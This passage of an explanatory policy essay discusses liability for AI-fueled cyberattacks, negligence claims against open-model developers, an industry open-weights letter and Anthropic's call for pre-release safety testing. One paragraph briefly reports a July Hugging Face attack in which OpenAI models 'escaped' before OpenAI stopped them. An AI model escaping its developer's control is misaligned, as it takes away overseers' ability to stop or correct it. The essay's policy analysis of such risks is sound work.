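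Trump's AI task force has urged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI overwhelmed, since precautions that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough, Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. The task force has also discussed how to get operators of critical systems to report attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to CNA. There is good reason to protect these reports, because other operators need the warning. But a state that also excused carelessness would weaken the operator's reason to spend the $300,000. It could instead bar courts from using a promptly filed report as evidence, while leaving victims free to prove negligence in other ways.

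Negligence law is a weaker tool against the developer of a cheap model, who probably could not pay the damages. Victims would have more to gain by suing a rich company that released the original weights, but they would have to show that the company had been careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, even though a stranger had modified the model and used it for a crime. A court can also only award money after the harm is done, which is a poor remedy if the harm is an epidemic.

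### Should open models stay largely free?

Many technology companies argued that restricting open models would do more harm than good in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on July 24, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and several, including Nvidia, earn money when other companies run open ones. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed.

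Part of the case for open weights is economic, since they let a hospital or a small business adapt a good model without training one or depending on a single supplier. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses first. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is risky, because those can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. They want lawmakers to base protections on demonstrated harms and to avoid "premature restrictions".

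Recent events give them some support. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, observes that the Hugging Face attack in July didn't involve open weights, since the models that escaped were OpenAI's own. However, OpenAI could stop those models and restrict later ones, which nobody could have done with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

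Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He agreed with much of the letter and denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would be pointless because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Calvin reasons similarly about the $10,000 model, and both men oppose rules that bind only people who weren't the problem. Amodei would instead keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

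Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. Mishcon de Reya regards the company's argument about China as more about national policy than safety. That criticism doesn't affect the narrower dispute over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories' argument that it does is much stronger for software than for viruses, because software flaws are much quicker to fix than vaccines are to make. Tests before release could therefore treat the two differently. Even in software, the months around the release of Mythos Preview suggest that defenders gain most when they have the model first.

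A state could require such tests unless Congress stopped it, but in practice it could impose them only on developers with business to lose in that state. Amodei says that effective testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Tests of an open model would also have to include attempts to fine-tune it for an attack, since anyone who downloads the weights can try the same.
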